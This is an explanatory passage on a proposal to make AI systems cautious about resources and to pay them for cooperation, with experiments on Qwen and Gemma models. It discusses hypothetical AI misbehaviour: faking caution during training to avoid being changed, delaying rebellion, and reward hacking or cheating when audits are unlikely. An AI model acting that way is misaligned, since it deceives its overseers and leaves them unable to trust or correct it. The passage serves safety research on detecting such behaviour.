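An AI with harmful goals might fake risk aversion. If it realised it was in training, it could give cautious answers to avoid being changed, then act differently later. Supporters reply that caution about resources is a simple trait, so training might instil it before the AI could deceive this way, and that even a rough version would help. The experiments above can't settle this, because a model that was faking would give the same answers. They also used imaginary money, and it isn't clear that the caution would extend to real offers.

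Another objection is that if $394 can buy an AI's cooperation, outsiders might easily buy it too. Supporters point out that offering more would make little difference, because with α = 0.01 an offer of $500 already provides 99.3% of the highest possible utility. If the AI gave a developer's offer of $500 a 61% chance of being honoured and a stranger's offer of a billion dollars a 60% chance, it would choose the developer's. Developers could also build up a record of paying, and the AI would have to consider that a stranger's offer might be a test. This reply is convincing only if developers keep their promises, and a persuasive outsider could still win the AI's trust.

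Critics also worry that a risk-averse AI would do poor work on tasks that need some risk, such as research. Supporters answer that the AI should be cautious only about its own resources. A trader who is careful with personal savings may still take risks with a fund's money if the pay rewards it. In the Gemma models, caution spread only weakly to a user's money, which is a good sign for this approach.

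Finally, paying an AI might just delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed. Supporters think the delay would be valuable because people could meanwhile pay the AI to reveal its harmful goals and help with safety research. The proposal is therefore a temporary measure, and Forethought presents it as one of several defences. Thornley co-authored both the Zhang and Dhoot experiments, which means much of the evidence comes from people close to the proposal.

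### Caution about money and caution about reward

These experiments concern risk over resources, which differs from risk over training reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on worked answers in which the cautious answer was always correct, so the gambles existed only in the text, not in the training signal. A risk-neutral learner, which maximizes expected reward, would also learn to write cautious answers about money if those answers earned the most reward.

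When checks are random, the uncertain payoff is the training reward, and the task may have nothing to do with money or odds. A model could become cautious about dollars and still cheat when a check is unlikely. Some training methods make a model cautious about the training reward itself, but they build in that attitude deliberately. For example, the method by Liu and colleagues trains a single model to follow whatever risk level the user chooses.

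There is better evidence that cheating can spread. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Dhoot and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which narrow training changed a wide range of behaviour. Neither result shows a risk attitude, because a cheat that reliably earns more than honest work involves no gamble. The models may instead have become more willing to break rules in general. Researchers could test this by offering a model lotteries that involve no misconduct, since a model that had only become less honest would have no reason to prefer the more variable ones.

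The same test would work for random checks. Researchers could train one copy of a model under the rare fine from the audit example and another under the frequent fine, both with pF = 1. For a third copy, cheating would earn exactly 0 every time. All three copies would then choose between written lotteries with stated odds and equal average payoffs, with the options presented in both orders and in several wordings.

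If the copy with the rare fine preferred only gambles with frequent small wins and a rare large loss, it would probably have learned to neglect rare losses. If it also preferred a coin that pays 7 or −7 to one that pays 2 or −2, that would suggest a more general taste for risk. But if it showed no preference, it could still have a habit of cheating and risking a check, because an attitude learned from training reward might not appear in questions about lotteries. The researchers would therefore also have to test it on new tasks where it could cheat and the odds of a check were different.
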